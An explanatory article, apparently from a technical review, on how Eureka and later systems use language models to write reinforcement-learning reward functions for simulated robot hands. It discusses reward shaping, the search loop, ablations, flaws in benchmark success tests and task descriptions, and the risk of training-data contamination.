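# Reward functions written by language models for dexterous manipulation: how Eureka and its successors are evaluated and where they fail

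## What is a reward function, and why have a language model write one?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a piece of code called the reward function scores each moment of the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to raise the total score. In robotics, a person normally writes the reward function. Since 2023, several research groups have instead used a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that can also write software. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) describes the best known of these systems and reports that its reward functions beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Most of these tasks involve dexterous manipulation, the handling of objects with fingered robot hands, and 20 of the 29 require two hands.

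### A robot hand and a cube

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a cube on its palm to a target orientation with its fingers, without dropping it. They used a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial five-fingered hand with 24 joints, 20 of them independently controllable. The learned controller, called the policy, is a neural network. About 12 times a second, it takes in the positions of the fingertips and the cube, along with the remaining rotation between the cube and its target, and outputs a change of angle for each controllable joint. When the cube reaches the target orientation, a new target appears. If the cube falls, the episode (one attempt from start to finish) ends.

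At every time step, the reward function returns a number r. Training aims to increase the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. This project, like most work on generated rewards for hands, uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as the learning algorithm. PPO runs the current policy for many episodes and trains a second network to predict how much reward will follow from any given state. It makes an action more likely in a state if the action led to more reward than predicted, and less likely if it led to less. PPO also limits the size of each update, because the data come from the old policy and provide little information about a very different one.

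Training takes millions of samples, too many for a physical hand, so it is done in a simulator. The OpenAI team used 384 machines that together produced about two years of simulated experience per hour. Parts of training are random, such as the network's starting weights and the actions it tries. A number called the seed fixes the randomness of one training run. Training twice on the same reward with different seeds produces two different policies, so careful researchers train several and report an average.

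### Sparse and shaped rewards

The simplest reward for the cube task indicates only success. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) used such a reward in a simulated version of the task, giving 0 at each step where the cube was in the target pose and −1 at every other step. The cube counted as in the target pose if its rotation was within 0.1 radian (about six degrees) of the target and, in the hardest variant, its position was also within a centimetre.

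This is a sparse reward, and it is hard to learn from partly because success by chance is so rare. A cube set down at a uniformly random orientation lands within 0.1 radian of a given target about once in 19,000 tries, and random movements of 20 joints are a poor way to reach even a random orientation. So in nearly every early episode, each action earns −1, and PPO has no basis for making any action more likely than another.

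Plappert and colleagues trained an older algorithm, DDPG, for 38 million time steps on most of their hand tasks. DDPG alone often failed to learn the tasks at all, with either a sparse or a distance-based reward. Adding hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as if the cube's final pose had been the target, produced policies that partly succeeded on every hand task. These policies did better with the sparse reward than with the distance-based one. One reason they gave is that a distance-based reward pushes the hand to start turning the object immediately, when it might do better to get a proper grip first. Sparse rewards can therefore help on hand tasks, but the same paper lists combining hindsight replay with PPO, the algorithm that studies of generated rewards mostly use, as an open problem.

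The usual remedy is a shaped reward, which has added terms that guide the learner before it first succeeds. Andrychowicz and colleagues used three terms for the cube:

rₜ = (dₜ − dₜ₊₁) + 5 · [target reached] − 20 · [cube dropped]

Here dₜ is the angle between the cube and its target before the step, dₜ₊₁ is the angle after it, and each bracket equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. Any turn toward the target earns reward immediately, even if the cube never reaches it. The 5 and the 20 are judgement calls, and with these values one drop cancels the bonus from four successes.

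Rewards for robot hands still look like this. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) trains a hand to keep a cube spinning, and its reward has three terms: the cube's speed of rotation about the vertical axis, a penalty for dropping it, and a penalty on the squared change in motor commands between steps. With the published weights, the penalty for a drop cancels the reward from five seconds of spinning at one radian per second. Someone had to think of the third term, which is unrelated to the cube and keeps the commands within the motors' speed and smooth enough for a physical hand.

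Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, measured how much shaping helps on the two benchmarks that Eureka uses. They trained PPO with five seeds per task on both the bare task reward and the benchmark's human-written shaped reward. Policies trained on the bare task reward generally did worse.

### The reward design problem

Ma and colleagues state the problem formally, adapting a definition from 2010. It has four ingredients:

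- a world model M, meaning the possible states, the possible actions, and the rule by which an action in one state leads to the next state;
- a space of possible reward functions;
- a learning algorithm A, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy A(R) trained on it in that world;
- a task score F, which takes a finished policy and returns a single number.

The problem is to find the reward function R that maximizes F(A(R)), the score of the policy A(R) trained with it. In Eureka's version, R is a program and the task is described in text. The designer can learn about F only by submitting a policy and seeing its score.

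R scores a single time step, while F scores a whole policy. For the cube, R is the three-term formula above, and F might be the number of targets the hand reaches before it drops the cube. Doubling all the weights in R doubles the total reward without making the hand any better at turning the cube, so two reward functions can only be compared by F, not by their reward totals. A policy can also earn a high total reward while scoring badly on F, which is called specification gaming.

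F(A(R)) depends on the learning algorithm A, so a reward is only ever good for a particular learner. Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this dependence in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a small grid game where the learner must find water and then food. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by the resulting task performance, first with a discount γ of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. For 107 reward functions, switching the learning algorithm from PPO to DDQN gave a rank correlation of −0.04. Rankings may be more stable in a hand simulator than in a toy game, but a claim that one reward beats another should name the learner and its settings.

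### Shaping that keeps the best policy

Adding terms to a reward function can change which policy is best. In one 1998 case, a learner on a simulated bicycle was rewarded for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added terms are safe. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Whenever an action takes the system from state s to state s′, add

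γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The optimal policy stays the same, because the added terms cancel along the way. Over two steps they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀),

and the middle state has dropped out. If the episode runs on indefinitely, or if the potential is zero where it ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That depends on the starting state, which no policy can influence. The converse appears in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* too: apart from rescaling the whole reward by a positive constant, any other change may make a worse policy come out on top, unless one assumes more about the environment.

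The first term of the cube reward, dₜ − dₜ₊₁, has this form as long as the target stays fixed, with Φ equal to minus the angle and γ equal to 1. If the discount is slightly below 1, the match is close but not exact.

Rewards that a language model writes freely carry no such guarantee, and Eureka does not check for one. An example that Ma and colleagues print for turning an object adds 0.5 times a measure of how close the orientation is to the target and 0.3 times a measure of how close the nearest fingertip is to the object, then subtracts 0.2 times a penalty for fast rotation. A hand can collect much of the fingertip term at every step by resting one finger against the object and never turning it. The penalty jumps to its full value once the rotation speed passes 0.5 and then shrinks as the object spins faster, so very fast spinning is barely penalized. To find out whether flaws like these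 do any harm, one has to train a policy with PPO and evaluate it with F.

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, but this helps less in practice than it sounds, because PPO may never get near that policy on a hard task. When Lee and colleagues used the benchmarks' shaped rewards as potentials, PPO did no better than on the bare task reward. People who write rewards by hand also mostly do without the guarantee. Booth and colleagues call such ad hoc shaping typically unsafe, meaning it is likely to change the optimal policy.

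### How people write rewards

To motivate Eureka, Ma and colleagues cite a survey by Booth and colleagues and report that 92% of practitioners in it design rewards by trial and error and 89% say the results are suboptimal. The survey had 24 respondents, from the AI research divisions of two companies and from two US universities, so the 92% represents 22 people.

The 89% figure is less reliable. Respondents could tick several answers when asked whether they had seen suboptimal *behaviour* after training. Four of the 24 ticked no, which leaves 20, or 83%. Counting ticks instead of people gives 89%, because 31 of the 35 ticks went to some version of yes. Eleven of those 31 went to an answer in which the respondent had changed the learning algorithm or its settings, not the reward. The survey supports little more than the conclusion that most of a small group had seen training go wrong.

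In an experiment in the same paper, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train a learner for the grid game. The learner must spend as many steps as possible not hungry, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Of the participants, 53% submitted a reward whose optimal policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. One participant reasoned that not being thirsty is good in itself, and so rewarded it even when the learner was hungry. The best policy under that reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. Nearly all participants (97%) added shaping, although the available algorithms could learn the game from the sparse reward.

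Lee and colleagues found similar mistakes in a task for a robot arm without a fingered hand. Twelve graduate students wrote rewards for opening a cabinet, and two of them got a sign wrong, so the arm earned reward for moving away from the cabinet. Policies trained with PPO on the students' rewards typically scored 0.44 times as high as those trained on the benchmark's own reward. The experts who wrote the benchmark rewards had more time and skill than these students. Still, there is no reason to think a reward found by trial and error is the best one available, so a machine could find a better one without knowing more about robotics than the experts.

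Writing a reward function also suits a language model fairly well. The model writes a short program from a description of the task, then revises it based on the results of training. Simulators that run on graphics processors have made training fast enough to repeat many times.

### Two forerunners from 2023

*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) limits the language model to setting the weights and target values of reward terms that people wrote beforehand. A first call to GPT-4 turns the user's request into a description of the motion by filling in a template, and a second call turns that description into code that sets these values. One reward term, for example, measures the gap between the height of the robot's body and a desired height, and the model supplies the desired height. A planner called MuJoCo MPC then searches for good actions afresh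 at every control step, without reinforcement learning, so a user sees the result immediately and can ask for changes.

The system reliably completed 90% of 17 simulated tasks, eight of them for an arm carrying a Shadow Hand, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the model sequences ready-made skills. Without the template, when the task was to open a drawer, the model often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but omitted one for bringing the hand to the handle. The template also makes the system less flexible, because every type of robot needs its own hand-made template and the design does not allow rewards that change over time. Yu and colleagues named writing reward functions from scratch as an important next step.

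In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a language model receives the instruction, a description of the environment as Python classes, a list of useful functions, and in some runs one worked example from another task. It then writes free-form reward code. Running the code and returning any error messages to the model cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero. PPO or a similar algorithm then trains a policy with the reward. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards did about as well as the expert-written ones or better, but all the tasks were for robot arms without fingered hands.

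When a policy fails, a person watches a video of it and describes what went wrong in plain words, and the model uses the description to revise the reward code. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of this feedback raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the first draft had drawn on a worked example, but helped much less when it had not. Eureka uses training statistics instead of human feedback, and searches over many drafts instead of starting from a single one.

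## How does Eureka produce a reward function?

Eureka alternates between writing reward functions and training policies with them. One complete execution of this loop, a search run, goes as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and part of the simulator's code, and writes 16 reward functions, called candidates.
2. Eureka trains one policy with PPO on each candidate that runs without crashing. Training takes place in Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator that runs thousands of copies of the robot in parallel on a graphics processor.
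3. Eureka measures each policy with the task score F and selects the candidate whose policy scored highest.
4. GPT-4 receives the selected candidate along with a text summary of its training, the reward reflection, and writes 16 new candidates.

Each search run generates 80 candidate reward functions in five rounds of 16. Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches for each task and used the best reward function from any of them.

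### What the language model receives

The task description is often a single sentence. For ShadowHand, the task of turning a cube with one Shadow Hand, it is "To make the shadow hand spin the object to a target orientation". Ma and colleagues used a benchmark's official description where one existed. The two-handed tasks have longer descriptions, some of which include advice. According to the description of the hand-over task, for example, one hand has to throw the object to the other.

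The code comes from the simulator's source files. A script extracts the function that computes the robot's observations, because this function names the variables a reward can use, such as the orientations of the cube and its target. The extract leaves out the human reward, so GPT-4 cannot copy it. A short extract also costs less to process and fits within the amount of text GPT-4 could take in at once.

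The rest of the prompt is the same for every Isaac Gym task. It contains instructions to write a function that returns the total reward and, separately, the value of each term, which Eureka later uses for the reflection. It also includes a suggestion to keep terms within a fixed range by using an exponential, with a constant called a temperature to control how steeply each term responds. Several instructions are meant to prevent crashes. For example, GPT-4 must give every input the correct data type and must not use variables that the environment lacks. The prompt contains no reward template like the one Yu and colleagues wrote for each robot, and no worked example from another task.

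### Why 16 candidates at once?

Generated code often crashes, for example because it uses an undefined variable or combines matrices of incompatible sizes. Xie and colleagues returned the error message to the model and asked for a correction. Eureka instead draws 16 candidates. If each crashes independently with probability p, all 16 crash with probability p¹⁶.

In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured p by running Eureka with a newer version of GPT-4 on 12 tasks for robots without fingered hands. On average, 17% of the candidates crashed, so the chance that all 16 in a batch crash is 0.17¹⁶, or about 5 × 10⁻¹³. On the worst task, unlocking a door, 32% crashed, which makes the chance about one in 80 million.

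These tiny probabilities assume that p stays the same from batch to batch. The 16 candidates are independent draws, but they share a prompt, and a misleading prompt raises p for all of them. At p = 0.9, a whole batch fails 19% of the time. Measurements by Sun and colleagues suggest that p varies. On the door task, the crash rate had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, apparently between batches, whereas batches of 16 draws at a constant 32% crash rate would have a standard deviation of about 12 points. Still, Ma and colleagues found at least one working candidate in the first batch for every task they tried.

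Crashes make the search smaller. At a crash rate of 17%, about three of the 16 candidates never reach training. Later systems avoid this loss by replacing faulty code before training begins.

### Selection and revision

Each working candidate gets one PPO run, with the benchmark's settings for the task. The run continues to its full length even if it is going badly, and *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) set out to reduce the computation this takes. In the examples that Ma and colleagues print, a candidate's score is the highest value of F at any point in its training. Because each candidate gets only one run, a mediocre reward can score highest in its round through a lucky seed. The final reward gets five new runs, which give a fairer estimate of how good it is but cannot recover a better candidate that the search dropped.

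Eureka saves the best reward function found so far and outputs it when the search run ends. In each new round, GPT-4 revises the best reward function from the latest round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. The results can therefore get worse for several rounds without the search losing its best reward function. Saving it matters because revision sometimes does harm. Sun and colleagues tested their own system, which revises one reward at a time, and found that performance fell considerably on two of nine robot tasks after the third revision. Neither task involved a fingered hand.

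The prompt for each new round contains only the original instructions, the last selected reward and its reflection. This keeps the prompt short, but GPT-4 cannot return to an idea from two rounds ago, and the prompt doesn't show whether the reward being revised is better or worse than the one before it.

Ma and colleagues call the procedure evolutionary search. It has mutation and selection, but each round has a single parent and Eureka never combines two candidates. This makes it closer to hill climbing, which repeatedly tries small changes and continues from the best result. Hill climbing can get stuck near a poor starting point, so Eureka restarts the search from scratch five times.

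### The reward reflection

The task score measures how well a policy did, but not which parts of the reward helped or hurt. The reward reflection is meant to provide that information. It lists the value of every reward term, the task score and the average episode length at regular checkpoints during training, along with the maximum, mean and minimum of each.

Ma and colleagues print a complete example for ShadowHand. The best reward of the first round had a single term, exp(−20d), where d measures how far the cube's orientation is from the target. The term is meant to equal 1 at the target and to fall quickly towards 0 away from it. After training, GPT-4 received these statistics, among others:

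| Quantity | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation term | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Task score | 0.00 | 0.83 | 8.83 | 9.29 | 4.81 |
| Episode length (steps) | 7.07 | 384.30 | 434.24 | 482.35 | 396.02 |

The task score appears in the reflection as "success_rate", but for this task it counts the targets reached in a row, so it can exceed 1.

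After the numbers, the prompt gives three rules of thumb for reading them:

- If the success rate is always near zero, rewrite the whole reward function.
- If a term barely changes during training, PPO cannot optimize it as written. Change its scale or temperature, rewrite it or drop it.
- If one term is much larger than the others, rescale it.

People wrote these rules, and they are the main advice on reward design that Eureka supplies. They mention no particular robot or task.

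In the ShadowHand example, the second rule is misleading. The rotation term hardly changes after the second checkpoint, while the task score grows tenfold. The term probably stays flat because each success brings a new target, so a faster hand still spends much of its time far from the next one. GPT-4's reply described the term as mostly adequate and noted that the success rate was rising. It kept the term and added a penalty for fast rotation to make the spinning steadier, although this penalty also fades at high speeds. The task score rose 12%, from 9.29 to 10.43. Each figure comes from one training run, and the second is the best of up to 16, so some of the gain may be luck.

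Eureka uses the task score to choose which candidate reward function to keep. It also gives GPT-4 the score's values from throughout training. These values show whether the policy is getting better at the task, which the reward terms alone may not show.

### Does the model's reasoning explain the improvement?

Ma and colleagues also started some searches from a human-written reward instead of a generated one. Two of the published examples, both for two-handed tasks, show how GPT-4 responds to a reflection.

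In the first task, one hand must hold a kettle and pour from it into a bucket held by the other. With the human-written reward, the success rate stayed at almost exactly zero throughout training. According to the first rule of thumb, GPT-4 should have rewritten the whole reward function, but the best revision kept the same three terms and changed their scales. Two of the terms measure each hand's distance from its handle, and the third rewards bringing the spout to the bucket. The revision raised the most that the spout term could add to the reward from 0.5 to 5. Ma and colleagues report a success rate of 0.11 for the human reward and 0.91 for the revised one.

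The second task is to throw an object from one hand to the other. The human reward was

exp(−10 · distance − 0.2 · rotation error),

and the reflection showed the distance to the target falling while the rotation error stayed near 2.2 radians. This is the situation that the second rule describes. GPT-4 replied that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance part alone. The code it wrote amounts to

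exp(−12.5 · distance − 0.1 · rotation error),

which halves the weight on rotation and raises the weight on distance. The success rate nevertheless went from 0.33 to 0.64. The task score for this task depends only on distance, so a smaller weight on rotation may well have been the right change, made for the wrong reason.

GPT-4's explanations are therefore poor evidence of why a revision worked. Eureka does not depend on them, because it trains a policy with each candidate reward function and keeps the one that scores best, regardless of GPT-4's reasoning for it.

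Another limitation, as *RDA* (2026) points out, is that Eureka reflects only on numerical statistics. A hand that drops the kettle and one that never grips it could both have a success rate of zero, and the averages may not distinguish them. *RDA* describes a later system that analyses images of the robot's behaviour.

### What happens without reflection or revision?

To test the reflection, Ma and colleagues ran a version of Eureka whose feedback contained only the task score at each checkpoint, without the values of the reward terms. This lowered the average human-normalized score over the nine Isaac tasks by 28.6%. On this scale, the sparse reward scores 0 and the human reward scores 1. Both versions received the task score, so the result measures only what the reward-term values contribute. Removing all feedback might lower the score further.

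The loss was greater on tasks with more variables to observe and control, which suggests that reflection may be useful for hands. But only two of the nine Isaac tasks use a fingered hand, and the 28.6% figure does not cover the 20 two-handed tasks. For this test, Ma and colleagues also averaged over the independent search runs, whereas their other experiments use the best run. Averaging is a sensible way to measure how reflection changes a typical search, but the effect on the best of five searches could be smaller, because only one of the five has to go well.

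Newer evidence comes from *MLREF* (2026), which describes a system in which a language model builds rewards from a pool of reusable pieces. Removing its reflection steps lowered performance by 53.3% on average over three tasks: two-handed bottle cap unscrewing, two-handed block stacking, and making a four-legged robot run. "Reflection" means something different here. The model lost both an initial reflection and a later reflection on the training feedback, so it wrote and improved the pieces directly from the task description and the raw feedback. Because both steps were removed together, the 53.3% does not show how much each one contributes. The earlier experiment supports the claim that detailed statistics help, while this one supports the claim that reflecting before writing code helps.

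A second ablation in the Eureka paper tests whether revising rewards works better than drawing more first attempts. Ma and colleagues compared 32 first attempts with two rounds of 16, so both versions tried the same number of rewards. The 32 first attempts did worse on both the Isaac tasks and the two-handed tasks. This is a fair test of a single revision. Ma and colleagues also call the evolutionary search indispensable for Eureka's final performance, but showing that would require comparing all five rounds with 80 first attempts.

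*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern outside dexterous manipulation, using a system that evolves the reward together with the observations the policy receives. On a robot-arm task, 30 independent samples averaged a 10.9% success rate, while the best evolved design reached 67%. Comparing an average with a best result exaggerates the difference, but even the best of the 30 samples fell far short of the evolved design on all four tasks compared.

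The choice of language model also matters. When Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5, Eureka's scores dropped but still matched or exceeded those of the human reward on most Isaac tasks. In *MLREF*, switching from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to the older GPT-4o lowered performance more than removing any other part of the system.

### What a search costs

Ma and colleagues ran everything on one machine with eight A100 GPUs, and each search run took less than a day. A PPO run needs at most 8 GB of GPU memory, so they estimate that four older V100 GPUs would also be enough. Five search runs on each of 29 tasks make 145 in total, with up to 11,600 trained policies. Running them in sequence on one machine would take up to 145 days.

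The language model adds a smaller amount of computation. Sun and colleagues counted about 663,000 tokens (word fragments) per search run, averaged over their 12 tasks. Each of their runs had a first batch and five revisions, for a total of 96 calls to the model. The procedure that Ma and colleagues describe makes 80 calls, which would use about 550,000 tokens at the same rate per call.

The original experiments are harder to repeat exactly than the hardware requirements suggest. Ma and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, which OpenAI had already deprecated when Sun and colleagues ran their comparison in 2024. Later studies use other models and sometimes other prompts. The version of Eureka in *RDA* runs on GPT-5. Its prompt, unlike the original, includes the condition for success and asks for a large one-time reward when the robot meets it. Scores reported for Eureka in different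 papers can therefore come from noticeably different systems.

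## Which tasks are used for testing, and what counts as success?

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks from two public benchmarks. Nine are from the set published with Isaac Gym, and 20 are from Bi-DexHands, in which two Shadow Hands handle everyday objects such as pots, pens and scissors.

### The nine Isaac Gym tasks

Two of the nine tasks use a robot hand. ShadowHand is the cube-turning task from the earlier examples, and AllegroHand is the same task with the four-fingered Allegro Hand. The ShadowHand policy takes in 211 numbers at every step and outputs 20, while the AllegroHand policy takes in 88 and outputs 16. By comparison, the policy for the simplest Isaac task, balancing a pole on a cart, takes in four and outputs one.

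The task score for both hands is the number of consecutive targets reached. A target counts as reached when the object's rotation is within 0.1 radian of it. The other seven tasks involve the pole, a quadcopter, a robot arm that opens a cabinet, a table that balances a ball, two four-legged robots and a humanoid. Their scores are in other units, such as distance or balancing time, so Ma and colleagues convert all nine scores to human-normalized scores before averaging them.

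### Where the two-handed tasks come from

*Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Bi-DexHands, a set of tasks based on studies of how children learn to use their hands. Each task is matched to the age at which people have a comparable skill. Pushing blocks corresponds to five or six months, swinging a cup to 11 months, opening a door to 13 months, pouring water to 48 months, and throwing two objects between the hands at once to adulthood.

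Some of these matches are loose. The milestone for pushing blocks only requires a child to reach out and touch one, whereas the simulated hands must move two blocks to set positions. The milestone for the bottle cap is twisting off a lid, but the simulated cap is on a sliding joint, so the hand has to pull it off. Matches like these are too loose to support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning has reached the level of a 48-month-old in two-handed manipulation. The ages do seem to track difficulty to some extent, since a single policy trained on all 20 tasks generally did worse on the ones matched to older children.

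Most of the two-handed policies output 52 numbers, 26 for each hand. *Skill-Adaptive Noise Scheduling for Diffusion Policies* (2026) explains that each hand has 20 controllable joints and a floating base with six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for rotation. The hands are not attached to arms, so a policy can move them through the air directly. Chen and colleagues suggest mounting each base on a robot arm to use the skills in the real world.

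The policy's input is much larger, typically 417 numbers in Eureka's version. Of these, 398 describe the hands: the position, speed and force of every joint, the motion of each fingertip and the forces on it, the position of each base, and the previous action. The other 19 describe the objects, including their exact positions. A real robot would have to estimate these positions from cameras or other sensors, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation of the benchmark.

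Chen and colleagues describe 19 of the 20 tasks individually, and Ma and colleagues give a different input size for 13 of those 19. For pouring from a kettle, the sizes are 428 and 417. A target pose and a rotation error in the longer list account for exactly the 11 extra values, so the two papers may describe different versions of the code.

Bi-DexHands suits a method like Eureka because it simulates tasks quickly. Chen and colleagues ran 2,048 copies of a task in parallel on one graphics card and simulated more than 30,000 steps per second. At that rate, the 100 million steps they used to train each policy take about an hour.

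### The human rewards

Chen and colleagues wrote the human rewards to a common pattern. In the throwing tasks, the reward depends only on how far the object is from its target pose:

exp(−0.2 · (α · distance + rotation error)),

where α sets the relative weight of distance and rotation. With α = 50, this is the hand-over reward that GPT-4 revised in the example above. Most of the other rewards have three parts: the distance from each hand to the place it should hold, and a measure of progress on the task itself. For lifting a pot, the published formula is

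0.2 − (left hand to left handle) − (right hand to right handle) + 3 · (0.985 − pot to target).

In the released code, the last term applies only when both hands are within 0.08 metres of their handles. The code also differs from the paper for pushing blocks, using exponentials of distances instead of plain distances. Eureka was compared with the rewards supplied with the benchmark, so the paper's formulas are only a rough guide to those rewards.

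Chen and colleagues wanted similar rewards across tasks partly because they also used the benchmark to train single policies on many tasks. They write that they tried their best "to avoid manual reward shaping for each task", as long as training still succeeded. Ma and colleagues describe the same rewards as the outcome of expert-level reward engineering. Experts did write them, but they aimed for a simple, uniform set that worked rather than the best possible reward for each task. A reward tailored to one task has an advantage over these rewards, whether a person or a language model writes it.

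### What the success tests measure

Chen and colleagues mostly compare learning algorithms by the total reward they collect. Ma and colleagues instead use a success test for each two-handed task, which they say the benchmark provides. A task's score is the average result over many simulated copies. The table gives ten of these tests, with distances in metres and angles in radians.

| Task | Goal | Test for success | Missing from the test |
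|---|---|---|---|
| Over | Throw an object from one hand to the other | Object within 0.03 of its target | Orientation of the object |
| Kettle | Pour water from a kettle into a bucket | Spout within 0.05 of the bucket | Tilt of the kettle; any water in the bucket |
| SwingCup | Turn a cup by its two handles | Rotation error below 0.785 | The last 45 degrees of the turn |
| PushBlock | Push two blocks to their goals | 1 if both are within 0.1; 0.5 if only the left one is | Any credit for the right block alone |
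| BlockStack | Stack two blocks | Both within 0.07 of their goals, and one block's height error below 0.03 | Whether the tower stands without support |
| BottleCap | Hold a bottle and remove its cap | Cap more than 0.03 from the bottle | Whether the cap falls |
| LiftUnderarm | Lift a pot by its handles | Pot within 0.05 of its target | Tilt of the pot; grip on the handles |
| GraspAndPlace | Put an object into a bucket | Object within 0.2 of the bucket | Whether the object is inside |
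| ReOrientation | Turn two objects, one in each hand | Rotation error below 0.1 | Apparently, the second object |
| Switch | Press two buttons | Sum of the buttons' heights below 1.35 | Whether each button is down |

The Kettle test is the furthest from its task's goal, which is to pour water. The simulator represents water with small balls, but the test does not count them, so a hand passes if it holds the kettle level with its spout next to the bucket. The human-written reward does not count the balls either, since all three of its terms measure distances. A high Kettle score therefore shows only that a policy can bring the spout to the bucket, whichever reward trained it. Checking whether it also pours would require counting the balls or watching the simulation.

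The SwingCup test allows 45 degrees of error. Ma and colleagues describe the task as rotating a cup by 180 degrees, while *Skill-Adaptive Noise Scheduling for Diffusion Policies* gives 90 degrees. The test is more lenient if the turn is 90 degrees, because the cup then passes halfway through the turn instead of three quarters of the way.

PushBlock gives partial credit, although Ma and colleagues state that all the two-handed tests are binary. A policy that always delivers only the left block scores 0.5, while one that delivers only the right block scores zero, even though the two solutions are equally incomplete. A policy that delivers both blocks in half of its attempts and neither in the rest also scores 0.5, so the average score cannot distinguish it from the policy that delivers only the left block.

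The success formula for ReOrientation contains only one rotation error, rot_dist. In the released reward code, rot_dist is the first object's rotation error, and the second object's has a different name. If the success test uses the names the same way, a policy can drop the second object and still pass.

Other gaps are probably less serious. A pot that reaches its target height has most likely been lifted by the hands, because nothing else in the task could lift it. None of the 20 formulas includes how hard the fingers press, how fast the objects move or how long the final state must last. These omissions matter more for a real hand than for comparing rewards in simulation.

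### Errors in the task descriptions

Several of the task descriptions that GPT-4 received are wrong, most clearly those for the four door tasks. Each task involves a double door with two handles, and the gap between the handles shows how far the door is open.

| Task | Instruction in the description | Printed test for the gap | Human reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorOpenInward | Close an open door | Above 0.5 | A wider gap |
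| DoorOpenOutward | Close an open door | Below 0.5 | A wider gap |
| DoorCloseInward | Open a closed door | Below 0.5 | A narrower gap |
| DoorCloseOutward | Open a closed door | Below 0.5 | A narrower gap |

All four instructions describe the opposite of the task's name. The names are correct, because the human-written rewards, both in the paper by Chen and colleagues and in the released code, favour opening the door in the "open" tasks and closing it in the "close" tasks.

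The mistake probably predates Eureka. Chen and colleagues describe the doors in pairs, as "a closed/opened door to be opened/closed", in the same order as the task names. Someone who split this phrase into separate descriptions could easily have swapped the halves. In Eureka's prompts, the description of each two-handed task begins "This class corresponds to", which is how a programmer would describe a piece of code. Rofunc, a robot-learning library with its own version of the benchmark's code, uses the same wording in its comments for the hand-over and block-pushing tasks.

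The Eureka paper prints the same success test for DoorOpenOutward as for DoorCloseInward, although the tasks are opposites, and this test conflicts with the human-written reward for DoorOpenOutward. As printed, it would count a closed door as a success before the hands had moved, so almost any reward would score close to 100%. The test is more likely a misprint, but confirming that would require checking the success test in the code that Ma and colleagues ran.

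These errors make the door tasks an odd test of whether a language model can turn an instruction into a reward. For DoorCloseInward, GPT-4 received a task name that meant "close" and a sentence that meant "open". If the success test follows the name, Eureka's search favours rewards that close the door over rewards that follow the sentence. Good results on these tasks may come partly from GPT-4 following the name instead of the sentence, and partly from the search discarding rewards that didn't follow the name.

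Two other descriptions contain mistakes. The one for CatchOver2Underarm describes a different task, in which the hands throw two objects at the same time. According to Chen and colleagues, CatchOver2Underarm has one object, which an upright hand throws to a hand with its palm facing up. Its input size of 422 also fits one object, since the task with two objects has an input size of 446. The description of Switch mentions a bottle, but the task is to press buttons. The paper by Chen and colleagues already contains this mistake.

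### Could the language models have seen the answers?

Keeping the human reward out of the prompt does not help if GPT-4 was trained on it. Ma and colleagues argue that the model is unlikely to have been trained on much about either benchmark, because its training data end in September 2021 and both benchmarks came out around that time or later.

The argument is good for the two-handed tasks. The Bi-DexHands code repository was created on 30 March 2022, six months after the cutoff, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The paper followed in June 2022.

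The argument is weaker for the Isaac tasks. *Isaac Gym*, the paper that introduced the simulator, appeared in August 2021, a month before the cutoff, and its environments include the Shadow and Allegro hands. Andrychowicz and colleagues published their three-term reward for turning a cube in a Shadow Hand even earlier, in 2018, so GPT-4 could have learned a good reward function for ShadowHand without seeing Isaac Gym's version.

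Later systems run on models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose training dates no longer rule out exposure to the human rewards. When companies trained these models, those rewards had been public for years, as had Eureka's paper, which includes examples of its best rewards. A model that has memorized this material can start its search from a reward that an earlier search already improved.

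Contamination matters less when comparing two search methods that use the same language model, because both have access to the same memorized material. The difference between their results is still some evidence about the search, although it could be misleading if one method's prompts trigger recall more often. Contamination is a bigger problem for the claim that a model designs better rewards than people do. A model that copied the human reward would only tie with it, but a model that copied one of Eureka's published rewards could win without any new design work.

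To check whether a model has memorized a benchmark's reward functions, a researcher could give it only the name of a task, ask for the reward function, and compare the answer with the real code. The researcher could also rename the variables and change the objects, so that a memorized reward no longer fits, and see whether performance drops. There seems to be no published test of this kind for either benchmark, so how much newer models benefit from memorization is unknown. Tasks written after a model's training cutoff would avoid the problem.

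### Which tasks do later papers use?

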